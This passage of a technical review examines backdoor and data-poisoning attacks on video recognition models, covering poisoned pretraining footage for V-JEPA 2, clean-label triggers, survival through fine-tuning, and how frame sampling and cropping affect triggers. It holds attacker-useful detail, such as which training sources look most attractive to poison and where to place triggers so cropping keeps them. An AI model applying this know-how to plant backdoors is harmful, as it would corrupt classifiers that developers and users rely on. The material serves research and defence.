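−log [ exp(s(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(vᵢ, tₖ)/τ) ],

where s measures similarity, the sum covers all captions in the batch, and τ sets how strongly the closest wrong captions count. There is also a version for pictures without text, which Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, describe. It uses two altered copies of the same picture in place of a clip and its caption.

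The amount of footage varies enormously. V-JEPA 2 used 22 million samples with more than a million hours of video, up from 2 million samples for its predecessor. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) tests a smaller backbone that learned from SAYCam, about 472 hours of head-camera video from three children. *LeVJEPA* (2026) trains a very small backbone in 12 hours on a consumer graphics card, using eight videos of people walking through cities, so a poisoner who supplied one of them would control an eighth of the collection. This backbone's features were much weaker. A classifier that used them reached 25.2% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, compared with 8.9% before pretraining.

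Some of this video data consists of photographs. V-JEPA 2 repeats each ImageNet picture 16 times to make a clip, and these clips make up a quarter of its training examples. For V-JEPA 2.1, Meta raised the number of pictures from 1 million to 142 million, in a collection of about 163 million items. Someone who can poison only still images may therefore be able to poison a video backbone, but it is unknown whether a pattern learned from still images also works in moving footage.

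### How a pattern could become linked to an action

Suppose a poisoner wants later classifiers to label videos containing a faint pattern as "archery". In video-text training, they could upload many different videos that contain the pattern, with subtitles about archery. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes the image version, in which the attacker adds a small patch to varied pictures and pairs them with captions about the target. As in a poisoned-label attack, the pictures have only the patch in common, so training moves the patch's features towards those captions.

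Altering only the text can be enough when the attacker wants particular pictures misclassified. In one experiment, *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) chose 24 pictures, assigned each a random wrong class and generated 35 misleading captions for each. An uploader could do something similar to HowTo100M by talking about the wrong subject in a video.

Without captions, the poisoner has to use footage that really shows archery. *DEFUSE* (2026) lists a similar attack on images, which adds poisoned pictures to those of the target class. Contrastive training matches two altered copies of the same picture, and a pattern that appears in both makes the match easy. If the pattern appears only in archery pictures, its features can end up close to those of archery in general. If a developer later trains a classifier on correctly labelled archery clips, the classifier learns to label that region of the feature space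 "archery", and a swimming video with the pattern may land there too.

VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 don't match pairs, so any link between the pattern and archery would have to form as the network learns to predict hidden parts of a clip. If the bow is hidden, a visible piece of the pattern helps the network predict what is missing. Training would then favour a backbone whose features represent archery whenever the pattern appears. The link might be weak, because the pattern would be useless in clips where the bow is visible and absent from other uploaders' archery footage.

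The kind of pattern probably matters too. V-JEPA 2 can predict a texture that stays the same in every frame, so it may learn to represent that texture, but its training does little to encourage representing random flicker, which is unpredictable. V-JEPA 2.1 keeps more detail about small areas, which could make a corner patch easier to learn.

Meta's filtering might not keep poisoned footage out. For YT-Temporal-1B, the largest part of V-JEPA 2's collection, software cut YouTube videos into scenes and selected those whose features resembled scenes in Kinetics and three other labelled datasets. This was meant to remove cartoons and other noise. A well-filmed archery video resembles Kinetics footage, and adding a faint pattern to it may barely change its features.

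### One backbone, many classifiers

Han and colleagues use a trigger linked to ships to illustrate how a backdoor passes from a backbone to a classifier. A developer using the backbone trains a classifier on clean, correctly labelled pictures, and it recognises ordinary trucks. When a truck picture contains the trigger, the backbone produces ship-like features and the classifier labels it a ship. The developer did nothing wrong, and another developer using the same backbone could get the same error.

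Reusing a video backbone is easy. For example, Meta's *V-JEPA 2* page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, gives a few lines of code that load the model for video classification. Training a comparable model is expensive, and *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this cost leads most users of image backbones to use third-party models, often of uncertain origin.

An attacker can exploit this by releasing a backdoored model or by poisoning data that someone else will train on. *BadCLIP++* (2026) calls data poisoning more realistic for image-text models, because their training collections are too large to clean thoroughly. *DSBA* (2026), which attacks through a released image backbone, acknowledges that its method works only on customers who get the model from an untrusted source. Poisoned web footage avoids this limit because a reputable laboratory could collect it and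 release the resulting backbone in good faith, but the poisoner then has no control over training.

A poisoned backbone would not give the attacker control of every classifier built on it. A pattern linked to archery would be of little use against a classifier that distinguishes fouls from dives, because archery is not one of its classes. The pattern might still cause errors, but the attacker couldn't choose them in advance.

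Smaller versions of a backbone might also inherit the problem. Mur-Labadia and colleagues released two smaller V-JEPA 2.1 models made by distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. Han and colleagues used distillation as a defence. They took a poisoned network and trained a new one, with the same design but random starting weights, to imitate it on a little clean data. This greatly reduced the success of two image attacks. However, if a laboratory distils on the same poisoned footage it used for pretraining, the trigger is also in the new network's training data.

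### Experiments on related models

As of early December 2026, no known experiment had poisoned the unlabelled video used to pretrain VideoMAE or V-JEPA. The arguments about those two models are therefore inferences from how they learn. Direct evidence comes from image backbones and from video models that do other tasks.

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) credits Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis with first showing, in 2021, that poisoned data can backdoor contrastive training. Later researchers poisoned unlabelled images, and the BadEncoder attack changed the weights of a trained backbone. Huang and colleagues recently found that when a trigger was present, nearly all of a backdoored image model's attention went to it, and masking random parts of the rest of the image hardly changed the features. Once the masking covered almost half of the trigger, attention returned to the real content and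 the features changed abruptly.

Masked pretraining would often hide a corner patch completely but leave parts of a full-frame texture visible, so a video poisoner might do better with a texture. A model trained on masked clips might also learn to react to fragments that Huang and colleagues' models did not respond to.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, attacked SAM 2, which outlines an object throughout a video after a user marks it with a point, a box or a complete outline. They assumed an attacker who retrains the published model on altered data and releases the result, aiming to make the outline disappear when the trigger is present. They altered 5% of the training set and measured the share of triggered frames in which the model outlined nothing.

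Ordinary backdoor training barely worked. With a faint texture as the trigger and a point marking the object, the model's outline of the object disappeared in 3.4% of frames, compared with 2.1% for an unpoisoned model. When a box or an outline marked the object instead, the model's outline never disappeared. Zhang and colleagues then changed the training so that the encoder (the backbone of SAM 2) gave triggered frames distinct features. Success rose to 95.3% with a point, 94.1% with a box and 66.1% with an outline.

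They traced the earlier failure to the encoder. In ordinary backdoor training, clean and triggered frames changed the encoder's weights in similar directions, so it never learned to distinguish the trigger. In a test with a solid patch as the trigger, retraining only the part that draws outlines gave an attack success rate of 3.9%. Retraining only the encoder raised this to 94.4% but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean video.

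An uploader can't change how a laboratory trains its model, so an uploader's chances against SAM 2 are closer to the 3.4%. This is only limited reassurance for action recognition, because ordinary backdoor training works on classifiers. SAM 2 also gets help that a classifier doesn't, because the user points out the right object. The attack did worst when the user supplied the most information.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) studies an attacker whose position is closer to an uploader's. The attacker only adds clips to the data on which a developer fine-tunes a published model. The target is a world model, which predicts how a scene will continue, in this case as seen from a car's front camera. In each altered clip, a delivery rider in yellow approaches during the first four frames, and the next four are the original footage with no rider. The clips need no labels because the model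 learns by predicting the later frames.

When 2.5% of the training clips were altered, or about 850 per pass through the data, the rider vanished from the predicted future in 86.2% of triggered tests. With 5% altered, the rider vanished in 92.5%, compared with 18.8% for a model fine-tuned only on clean clips. The rule was not very precise. At the higher rate, a rider in blue also vanished in 34.2% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%.

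Shuai and colleagues then froze the world model and trained a driving module on top of it with clean data. In 86.2% of tests at the higher rate, the rider vanished and the module also chose to keep going. The clean system made both errors in 12.5% of tests. These tests used recorded video, so no car acted on the predictions.

This is good evidence that altered clips can teach a video model a rule without labels, and that a module trained separately on clean data can inherit that rule. But the rule was about what would happen next in the scene, not the name of an action. The poisoning also took place during fine-tuning on a small dataset, whereas poisoning 2.5% of V-JEPA 2's pretraining collection would mean altering about 550,000 items.

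### Survival through fine-tuning

A developer who freezes the backbone, as Meta does in its V-JEPA 2 tests, trains only the classifier, so any backdoor in the backbone remains. Fine-tuning the whole backbone on clean labelled clips changes its weights and may erase the backdoor.

Experiments on images show that fine-tuning weakens some attacks much more than others. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested earlier attacks on released image backbones, and success rates often fell to 1–3% when they fine-tuned the whole model for a new task. One of these attacks had dropped from 99% to 0% in its developers' own experiments when they stopped freezing some of the layers. Jin and colleagues' own attack reached up to 97% after full fine-tuning. The attacker must release the backbone, guess roughly what it will be used for and collect some similar data, and Jin and colleagues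 don't claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks.

Some of their success rates include pictures from the target class. On a two-class set of tissue images, the rate was 92% by that measure, but it fell to 72% when they counted only cases where the trigger changed the model's answer from the other class to the target.

Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor from SAM 2 either. Zhang and colleagues trained the model that responded to the solid patch for ten more passes over clean data equal in size to 10% of the original set. The attack's success rate rose from 93.0% to 97.8% with a point and from 92.2% to 98.4% with a box, and fell only from 48.3% to 44.1% with an outline. *BadVideo* (2025), an attack on models that generate video from text, still succeeded more than 80% of the time after up to 100 passes over the same proportion of clean data.

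Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, released backdoored world models that other software used to choose actions. In the strongest cases, the trigger controlled every action. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data preserved normal performance, but the trigger still caused failures. More aggressive fine-tuning stopped these failures, but only after it had badly damaged performance without the trigger.

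In the SAM 2, world-model and *Poison-then-Hide* experiments, the attacker trained the model and could make the backdoor durable. An uploader can't do that, and full fine-tuning removed even some backdoors planted by attackers who could. An uploader would probably have the best chance against developers who freeze the backbone. Shuai and colleagues tested only that case, since they never fine-tuned the poisoned world model again on clean clips.

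### Share or number

If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training data, it becomes harder to plant as collections grow. A poisoner who needed 0.1% would have had to place 2,000 videos in the collection used to train the first V-JEPA, and 22,000 in V-JEPA 2's. If a fixed number of poisoned videos is enough, larger collections are easier targets, because they contain more videos from strangers and nobody has time to look at each one.

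For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents could backdoor models of different sizes, even though the larger ones trained on more text. Carlini and colleagues' image-text experiment also succeeded with 1,000 poisoned pictures in a collection of 400 million, although it affected only one fixed picture.

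The experiments on video don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of altered examples or on their share of the training set. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share from 2% to 15%, success rose from 89.6% to 95.3% with a box and from 47.2% to 74.3% with an outline. Shuai and colleagues also got a stronger effect by doubling the share. But both studies kept the dataset the same size, so the number of altered examples grew along with the share. A proper test would keep that number fixed and add increasing amounts of clean video.

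The language result may not carry over to video. A poisoned document can contain both the trigger and the text that the attacker wants to follow it, so the model is trained on the unwanted behaviour during pretraining. A poisoned archery video contains the trigger and the action, but the label "archery" is added only when someone trains a classifier. For the attack to work, the model's features have to link the trigger to the action during pretraining, and that link has to last until the developer adds the labels.

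V-JEPA 2 draws some of its training data more often than the rest, because Meta gave each source a fixed sampling probability. The number of poisoned videos is therefore not enough to tell how often the model trains on them. The table shows the effect for 1,000 poisoned items, which make up 0.0045% of the 22 million whichever source they are in.

| Source | Items | Share of training examples | Share from 1,000 poisoned items | How often each item appears, relative to YT-Temporal-1B |
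|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2 | 168,000 | 5.6% | 0.033% | 34 times |
| Kinetics | 733,000 | 18.8% | 0.026% | 26 times |
| HowTo100M | 1.1 million | 31.8% | 0.029% | 29 times |
| YT-Temporal-1B | 19 million | 18.8% | 0.001% | 1 |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 25.0% | 0.025% | 25 times |

The gap may be smaller in practice, because filtering removes some YT-Temporal-1B footage and the rest appears more often. Still, HowTo100M looks like the most attractive target, because its videos appear about as often as those in Kinetics and entered the collection without anyone voting on them.

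Training uses only a small part of a long video each time the video appears. The average video in HowTo100M lasts about seven minutes, and V-JEPA 2 received 16 frames at a time for most of its training. The sampled frames would usually miss a trigger in one short scene, so a poisoner would have to put it throughout the video.

The length of training also changes how much a poisoned video can affect the model. VideoMAE V2's 800 passes gave it many chances to learn from each clip. The SAYCam backbone received only 467,232 clips in total, or about 260 hours of viewing according to *Probing Where Surprise Happens*. If those clips came from the full 472 hours of recordings, at least 45% of the footage was never used in training, and poison in that part would have had no effect.

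## Large inputs and few labelled clips per class

A developer with a pretrained backbone still needs labelled clips to train a classifier, and small datasets often have only about a hundred per action. If people check the labels, a poisoner has to use a clean-label attack, which alters clips that really show the target action. The first study of backdoors in video classifiers, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020), tested a clean-label attack that had succeeded on small photographs. It fooled I3D on only 1.1% of triggered videos, but changing the trigger raised the figure to 82.2%.

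### An image attack tried on video

Turner, Tsipras and Madry designed the original attack for still images. It keeps the correct label on each chosen image but adds a faint adversarial perturbation, which makes the real content harder to recognise, and then a small fixed pattern as the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on five datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs, and VOC2012-10 has larger photographs of ten kinds of object. UCF-10 consists of ten classes picked at random from UCF-101. In every test, they altered 30% of the target class and used a trigger that covered 1% of the picture. They used ResNet-50, an image network, for the photographs and I3D for the videos.

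| Dataset | Classes | Training examples in target class | Altered examples | Altered share of whole training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 150 | 0.3% | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | 10 | about 400 | about 120 | about 3% | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | 10 | about 100 | about 30 | about 3% | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 101 | 30 | 0.3% | 1.1% |

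"Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models" lists four conditions that make image backdoor attacks likely to fail, all of which apply to UCF-101. The first is that poisoned clips keep their correct labels, so the network can learn the class while ignoring the trigger. The second is the number of input dimensions. A 64-frame clip at 224×224 has about 3.2 million pixels, compared with 1,024 in a CIFAR picture, and the extra content may give the network more ordinary evidence to rely on. The third is high resolution, which is listed separately because it affects photographs too. The fourth is a "sparse dataset", with many classes and few examples of each, in which the trigger may appear only a few dozen times per pass through the data.

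### What else differed between the datasets

Ten-class video was easier to attack than ten-class photographs at high resolution (47.2% versus 25.2%), even though the video class had about a quarter as many examples. These results therefore don't show that video itself protects a model.

It is unclear whether the UCF-10 frames were also high resolution. Zhao and colleagues label the dataset low resolution in their results, but their experimental description says both video models used 224×224 frames. If UCF-10 was low resolution, the natural comparison is with CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded more often (78.2% against 47.2%). That gap could be due to the number of altered examples, which was 1,500 for CIFAR-10 and about 30 for UCF-10, or to the different networks used in the two tests.

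UCF-10 and UCF-101 are a closer comparison because their videos come from the same collection and the model is I3D for both. They have about the same number of clips per class, so a shortage of examples per class can't explain the fall from 47.2% to 1.1%. But UCF-101 has ten times as many classes, and therefore about ten times as much clean video for every altered clip.

Some of the gap may come from chance. If a trigger only made a model's predictions random, about 10% of them would be the target class with ten classes and about 1% with 101. The 1.1% on UCF-101 is therefore no better than chance, and chance could also account for part of the 47.2% on UCF-10.

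Hammoud and colleagues provide better evidence that correct labels matter. When they allowed wrong labels and altered 10% of the training set, five image triggers exceeded 99% success against I3D on the full UCF-101. This comparison isn't perfect either, because they altered about thirty times as large a share of the dataset as the 2020 study did. They also pointed out that the earlier study had tested only clean-label attacks with visible patches, and complained that its discouraging conclusion had held back research on video backdoors.

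To measure what video adds to the vulnerability, someone could train an image model on single frames and a video model on clips from the same recordings. Both would need the same classes, resolution and number of altered examples.

### A trigger that resembles the target class

Zhao and colleagues kept the labels correct and looked for a trigger that a network would learn more easily. They trained a model on clean data, then adjusted a small patch until the model classified videos of other actions as the target class whenever the patch was present. They called the patch universal because the same one had to work on all the videos.

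If the target class is "apply eye makeup", such a patch concentrates the features that the clean model uses to recognise that class. Another model trained for the same task will probably learn to use similar features, so the patch fits the label from the start, unlike an arbitrary pattern, which becomes connected with eye makeup only through training.

They also weakened the altered clips' own features, as the original attack does. The training loss shows why this can help. If a model gives the listed label probability p, the loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to the score for that label is

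p − 1.

The size of this derivative, 1 − p, measures how strongly the example pushes the model to raise that score. If the model already recognises an eye-makeup clip with p = 0.95, the push is only 0.05, and the trigger gains little weight. If weakening the features lowers p to 0.4, the push rises to 0.6, and the trigger is one of the few clear signals left in the clip. In a poisoned-label attack, the clip shows a different action from its label, so p starts near zero and the push is close to 1 without any weakening.

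Zhao and colleagues tried two ways to weaken the clips. One made the clean model misclassify a clip as a different action, and the other made the model give every action a similar probability. They combined these methods with three kinds of trigger, altering 30% of the clips in the target class each time.

| Trigger and dataset | Features left alone | Clip resembles another action | Model undecided |
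|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, UCF-101 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random pattern that changes with each frame, UCF-101 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Optimised patch, UCF-101 | 61.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| Fixed pattern, HMDB-51 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Random pattern that changes with each frame, HMDB-51 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Optimised patch, HMDB-51 | 69.2% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The optimised patch accounted for most of the attack's success. Weakening the clips added 12 to 21 percentage points to the patch's success rate, but almost nothing to that of the other triggers. The fixed pattern on clips that resemble another action is the original image attack. Its success rate was 1.1% in the first comparison and 0.0% here, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

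The optimised patch also changes from frame to frame, but so does the random pattern, which failed, so change over time wasn't enough. The extra frames may have helped the optimisation by giving the attacker more pixels to adjust. A patch 20 pixels wide has 400 pixels in a photograph and 25,600 in a 64-frame clip. Zhao and colleagues blamed the large input for the first attack's failure, but it may have made the second attack easier, though they didn't test this.

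The result held across ten target classes in UCF-101. Success averaged 82%, ranging from 70.2% for horse racing to 91.3% for playing the dhol, a type of drum. The original attack never exceeded 3.8% on the same classes. Accuracy on clean videos showed no obvious decline. These figures are for a model that receives only colour frames. Adding optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves, lowered success.

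Success rose from 61.2% with a patch 16 pixels wide to 93.7% with one 28 pixels wide, though a larger patch is also easier to notice. The paper gives the area of the 16-pixel patch as 0.005% of the frame, but the patch covers 256 of the frame's 50,176 pixels, or about 0.5%. The paper probably reports the fraction 0.005 with a percent sign added by mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also ran both attacks on photographs, using the 20-class VOC2012 collection, which has about 400 pictures per class at 224×224 pixels. Their patch beat the original trigger there too, so the original attack's weakness was not limited to video.

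### How much of the class to alter

The optimised patch works less well if the attacker alters too few clips or too many. Zhao and colleagues measured success rates above 60% when they altered between 20% and 70% of the clips in the target class. The success rate dropped sharply outside that range and was close to zero when they altered the whole class.

The drop at the low end indicates that the poisoning contributed to the attack's success. The attacker optimised the patch to fool a clean model, so the patch alone might fool any model trained on UCF-101. If that were the whole explanation, altering fewer clips would have made little difference. The published tables don't include the patch's success against an unpoisoned model, so they don't show how much the poisoning contributed.

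Zhao and colleagues suggest that the drop at the high end occurs because a model with few clean examples of the target class learns almost nothing about how the action normally looks. It then relies on something more prominent in the altered clips than the patch. This may be the perturbation that weakens their features, because every altered clip contains it and the triggered test videos do not. Nobody has confirmed this explanation.

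The paper also gives an impossible figure for the smallest successful attack, reporting 68.1% success with 0.001% of the dataset altered. UCF-101 has 13,320 labelled clips, so 0.001% of it is about an eighth of one clip. The figure may again be a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake, which would make it 0.1% of the dataset, or about 10% of the target class. But the paper also reports that success drops dramatically when less than 20% of the class is altered, which fits poorly with 68.1%. The figure is therefore not good evidence that altering a handful of clips is enough for an attack to succeed.

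Better evidence on small numbers of clips comes from event cameras, which record brightness changes at each pixel instead of full frames. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted clean-label backdoors in models that classify these recordings. One of their datasets, which contains gestures, has 97 training recordings in the target class, almost the same number as in the eye-makeup class, and another has 900.

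| Altered recordings | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 97 | 9% | 16% |
| 19 of 97 | 20% | 34% |
| 29 of 97 | 30% | 83% |
| 48 of 97 | 49% | 84% |
| 9 of 900 | 1% | 84% |
| 45 of 900 | 5% | 100% |

Nine altered recordings were far more effective in the larger class, where they made up a much smaller share. Riaño and colleagues conclude that success depends not only on the altered share but also on the number of examples, the dataset and how well the model fits it. Their results varied considerably between training runs, and the models had trained on clean data before the poisoned examples were introduced. Still, about thirty altered recordings in a class of roughly a hundred were enough for the attack to succeed. A small class therefore doesn't reliably protect a model, although the gesture dataset has only 11 classes, compared with 101 in UCF-101.

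### What the attacker has to know

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's network architecture and has access to the training data, but knows nothing else about how the victim trains. The attacker needs the architecture and the data to train the clean model and optimise the patch.

A dataset maintainer has the data and could guess the architecture, but an uploader usually knows neither the final list of clips nor the model. The uploader could film or download other videos of the same actions and train a stand-in model on them, but the 2020 experiments don't show whether a patch made with that model would work.

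Ordinary training methods also weaken the attack. When frames were randomly sampled, cropped or rotated during training, the attack's success rate against I3D on UCF-101 fell from 82.2% to 56.3%. Most developers use some random cropping and sampling, so an attacker could probably expect something closer to the lower figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest altering more clips to compensate. That may help up to a point, but in their tests the success rate dropped once more than 70% of the clips in the class were altered.

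A later experiment suggests that the attacker does not need to know the exact architecture. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, attacked a detector that distinguishes live faces from replayed recordings. Their trigger was a faint colour flicker, which they added only to correctly labelled live training videos. When they added it to a random 30% of those videos, the detector accepted only 2.2% of triggered recordings as live.

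They then trained a stand-in model on the same data and altered the live videos it classified with the least confidence. This should help because, by the derivative above, an uncertain example has a low p and therefore a stronger effect on training. Success rose to 52.4%, or 63.4% when they also weakened the videos' features. It reached 99.4% when they made the flicker stronger at test time than in training.

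The stand-in and the victim both combined an image network with an LSTM, but their image networks were different. Guo and colleagues then replaced the victim with I3D, which handles time quite differently, and the attack worked even better. At the original strength, the flicker worked in 92.1% of tests with uncertain videos and 94.2% with weakened features. But I3D's accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 99% to about 94%, which a careful buyer might notice.

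This attacker must see the whole training set to find the uncertain videos. The detector has only two classes, with 410 live videos for training, so altering 30% of the target class meant altering 123 videos. The experiment is good evidence that clean-label attacks can work on video with an imperfect stand-in, but it doesn't test them in a dataset with many classes.

Public backbones have since made the victim's model easier to guess. Guo and colleagues wrote that an earlier attack on action recognition assumed the developer would freeze the backbone and train only a linear classifier, which they called unrealistic. That setup now closely resembles how Meta tests V-JEPA 2. An attacker who correctly guesses the public backbone can download the same weights and compute exactly the features the classifier will receive, which leaves the labelled data as the remaining obstacle.

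### Newer clean-label attacks

The 2020 experiments remain the standard example of a clean-label attack on action recognition. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues and the video segmentation study by Zhang and colleagues, both from late 2025, still cite them for this attack. No newer study appears to have tested a clean-label attack on a large pretrained transformer using ordinary action videos.

Related work on video has studied other tasks. *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) includes a clean-label version of an attack on software that follows an object through a video. The attack places a trigger pattern over the real object, so the recorded position stays correct while the software learns to follow the pattern. Trackers don't classify actions, so this work doesn't show whether having many classes protects a model.

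Image attacks have meanwhile become much less demanding. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a trigger without training data or a stand-in model. They reasoned that neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so a faint pattern in which neighbours always differ should stand out from natural variation. The attacker still has to alter pictures from the target class, but doesn't need to see pictures from any other class.

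The older attack by Turner and colleagues hardly worked when the poisoner could alter only a few pictures, and only slightly. The new trigger did much better under the same limits:

| Dataset | Altered pictures | Share of target class | Older attack | New trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 0.2% | 96.4% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 520 | 40% | 0.1% | 83.8% |

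Unpoisoned models assigned at most 5.2% of the triggered pictures to the target class, so the high rates came from the poisoning. The CIFAR-100 result weakens the case that a dataset with many classes is safe, at least for small pictures. At 224×224, the resolution many video models use, the attack still needed many altered pictures. Success fell to 59.2% with 460 altered ImageNet pictures instead of 520, and even 460 is more than four times the number of training clips in the eye-makeup class.

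Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks on the poisoned ImageNet pictures, which is closer to how developers build video classifiers. The attack success rate was 82.1% for ResNet-50 and 79.2% for Swin-T, a transformer. It was only 35.8% for a transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but that model also recognised ordinary pictures less accurately. These results give little reason to expect that a pretrained video transformer's design would protect it from clean-label attacks. This particular trigger might still work poorly on video, because compression and resizing tend to blur differences between neighbouring pixels.

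Another recent method leaves the trigger out of the training data, so searching the data for it would find nothing. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, made faint changes to a small number of correctly labelled pictures so that a real object in front of the camera would later activate the backdoor. They tested the method on face recognition and animal classification, but not on video.

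## Frame sampling, cropping and ordinary video faults

Random sampling and cropping weakened Zhao and colleagues' clean-label attack. Training programs use these steps to add variety, not for security, but they can remove a trigger before the model receives the clip. How often that happens depends on how much of the video carries the trigger and on who trains the model, because an attacker who trains the model can add the trigger after these steps.

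### The chance that a marked frame reaches the model

Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to one of them and the training program draws 32 frames at random. The model then receives the marked frame with probability 32/300, or about 11%. If the attacker marks m frames, the probability that the model receives at least one is

1 − C(300 − m, 32) / C(300, 32),

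where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from n. The sample contains 32m/300 marked frames on average.

| Marked frames in the video | Chance that the model receives at least one | Average number received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 43% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 68% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 90% | 2.1 |
| 75 | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 16 |

Many programs take consecutive frames instead of drawing each one separately. A run of 32 frames can start at 269 places in this video. The run includes a given frame near the middle 12% of the time, but the first frame only 0.4% of the time. Marking ten neighbouring frames in the middle raises the chance of including a marked frame to only 15%. If the ten marked frames are spread evenly through the video, every run includes at least one.

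If a program instead takes evenly spaced frames, about one in every nine, marking neighbouring frames is more reliable than marking scattered ones. Ten neighbouring frames always include a sampled one, while ten scattered frames may all be skipped. A poisoner who doesn't know the sampling method would have to mark a large part of the video.

A marked frame has many chances to be sampled during training. Hammoud and colleagues trained for 40 passes over UCF-101. If a program drew a new sample of 32 frames from a 300-frame clip on each pass, it would include a single marked frame about four times in 40 passes, with about a 1% chance of never including it. On the other 36 or so passes, the clip would appear without the trigger. It would then be an ordinary correct example in a clean-label attack, but a mislabelled one in a poisoned-label attack, where it could lower clean accuracy without strengthening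 the backdoor.

Repeated sampling helps the attacker less at test time. If the model averages its predictions over ten random views of a video with the trigger in one frame, only about one view will contain the trigger. The trigger must appear in most views to change the prediction reliably, so the attacker has more reason to repeat it in the test video than in the training videos.

### Corners outside the crop

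Cropping can remove the edges of the picture, just as sampling can skip frames. When a program scales the shorter side of a 320×240 video to 256 pixels, the picture becomes about 341×256. A 224×224 crop then has 118 possible horizontal positions and 33 vertical ones, or 3,894 in total. If a 20×20 patch sits in the bottom right corner of the scaled picture, about 10% of these crops include some part of it, and only one includes all of it.

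A single central crop at test time misses this patch completely. If the test uses three full-height crops at the left, centre and right, only the right-hand crop includes the patch, so it can affect only a third of the average.

Zhao and colleagues put their patch in the bottom right corner, and it still worked in 56.3% of tests with random sampling and cropping. That rate is higher than this example suggests, possibly because their program cropped only some of the frames.

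An attacker can keep cropping from removing the trigger by spreading a texture over the full frame, so that it appears in every crop. A patch in the middle also appears in every crop, but people are more likely to notice it there. Moving the patch to a new place in each frame should also help, since a crop is unlikely to remove it from all of them.

### Five image triggers on three datasets

Hammoud and colleagues listed sampling and cropping among the obstacles to a video backdoor, but their attacker trains the model and can avoid both. In their main tests, all 32 frames of every altered clip carried the trigger, so the results measure how well a model learns a trigger it always receives.

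The study first appeared in 2023, and the final version was presented in June 2024 at a workshop of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. It took five triggers from research on still images: a small patch, a second image blended over the first, a wave pattern of light and dark stripes, a slight warping, and a change to two of the frequencies that make up the picture.

The researchers applied each one in two ways. In the static version, every frame received the same trigger. In the dynamic version, the trigger varied from frame to frame, for example by moving the patch or changing the width of the stripes. (Other researchers have designed triggers that exist only as a pattern across time.)

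They altered 10% of the clips in each training set and gave them the target label. The model was I3D, pretrained on Kinetics-400. They used UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, a subset of Kinetics-400 with actions that people can recognise by sound. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Trigger | UCF-101, static | UCF-101, dynamic | HMDB-51, static | HMDB-51, dynamic | Kinetics-Sounds, static | Kinetics-Sounds, dynamic |
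|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Blended image | 99.3 | 99.4 | 86.7 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 95.8 |
| Stripes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Warping | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Frequency change | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 95.3 |

On UCF-101, clean accuracy was between 93.95% and 94.29%, compared with 93.95% for an unpoisoned model. It fell by up to 2.6 percentage points on HMDB-51 and rose slightly on Kinetics-Sounds.

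In Hammoud and colleagues' tables, varying the trigger raised attack success in 11 of the 15 comparisons but clean accuracy in only five, although they concluded that it almost always improved both. Most of the gains in success were tiny because it was already close to 100%. The one large gain was for the blended image on HMDB-51. The dynamic version of that trigger used fresh random noise in each frame, so the model must have learned to respond to noise in general rather than to one fixed picture.

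The other two models, SlowFast and TSM, were no harder to attack. On UCF-101, the patch, stripes and frequency change succeeded in 98.5% to nearly 100% of tests against SlowFast and 97.8% to 100% against TSM. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the unpoisoned models' 96.72% (SlowFast) and 94.77% (TSM). TSM handles time differently from I3D and SlowFast, so the attack does not depend on one way of handling time. However, all three models had a ResNet-50 design and the same kind of pretraining, and the study did not include a transformer.

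### How many frames need the trigger

Hammoud and colleagues also tested putting the trigger in only some of the 32 frames, using the same number of frames in training and testing. The success rates for the static triggers are shown below in percent, with the main results in the 32-frame columns.

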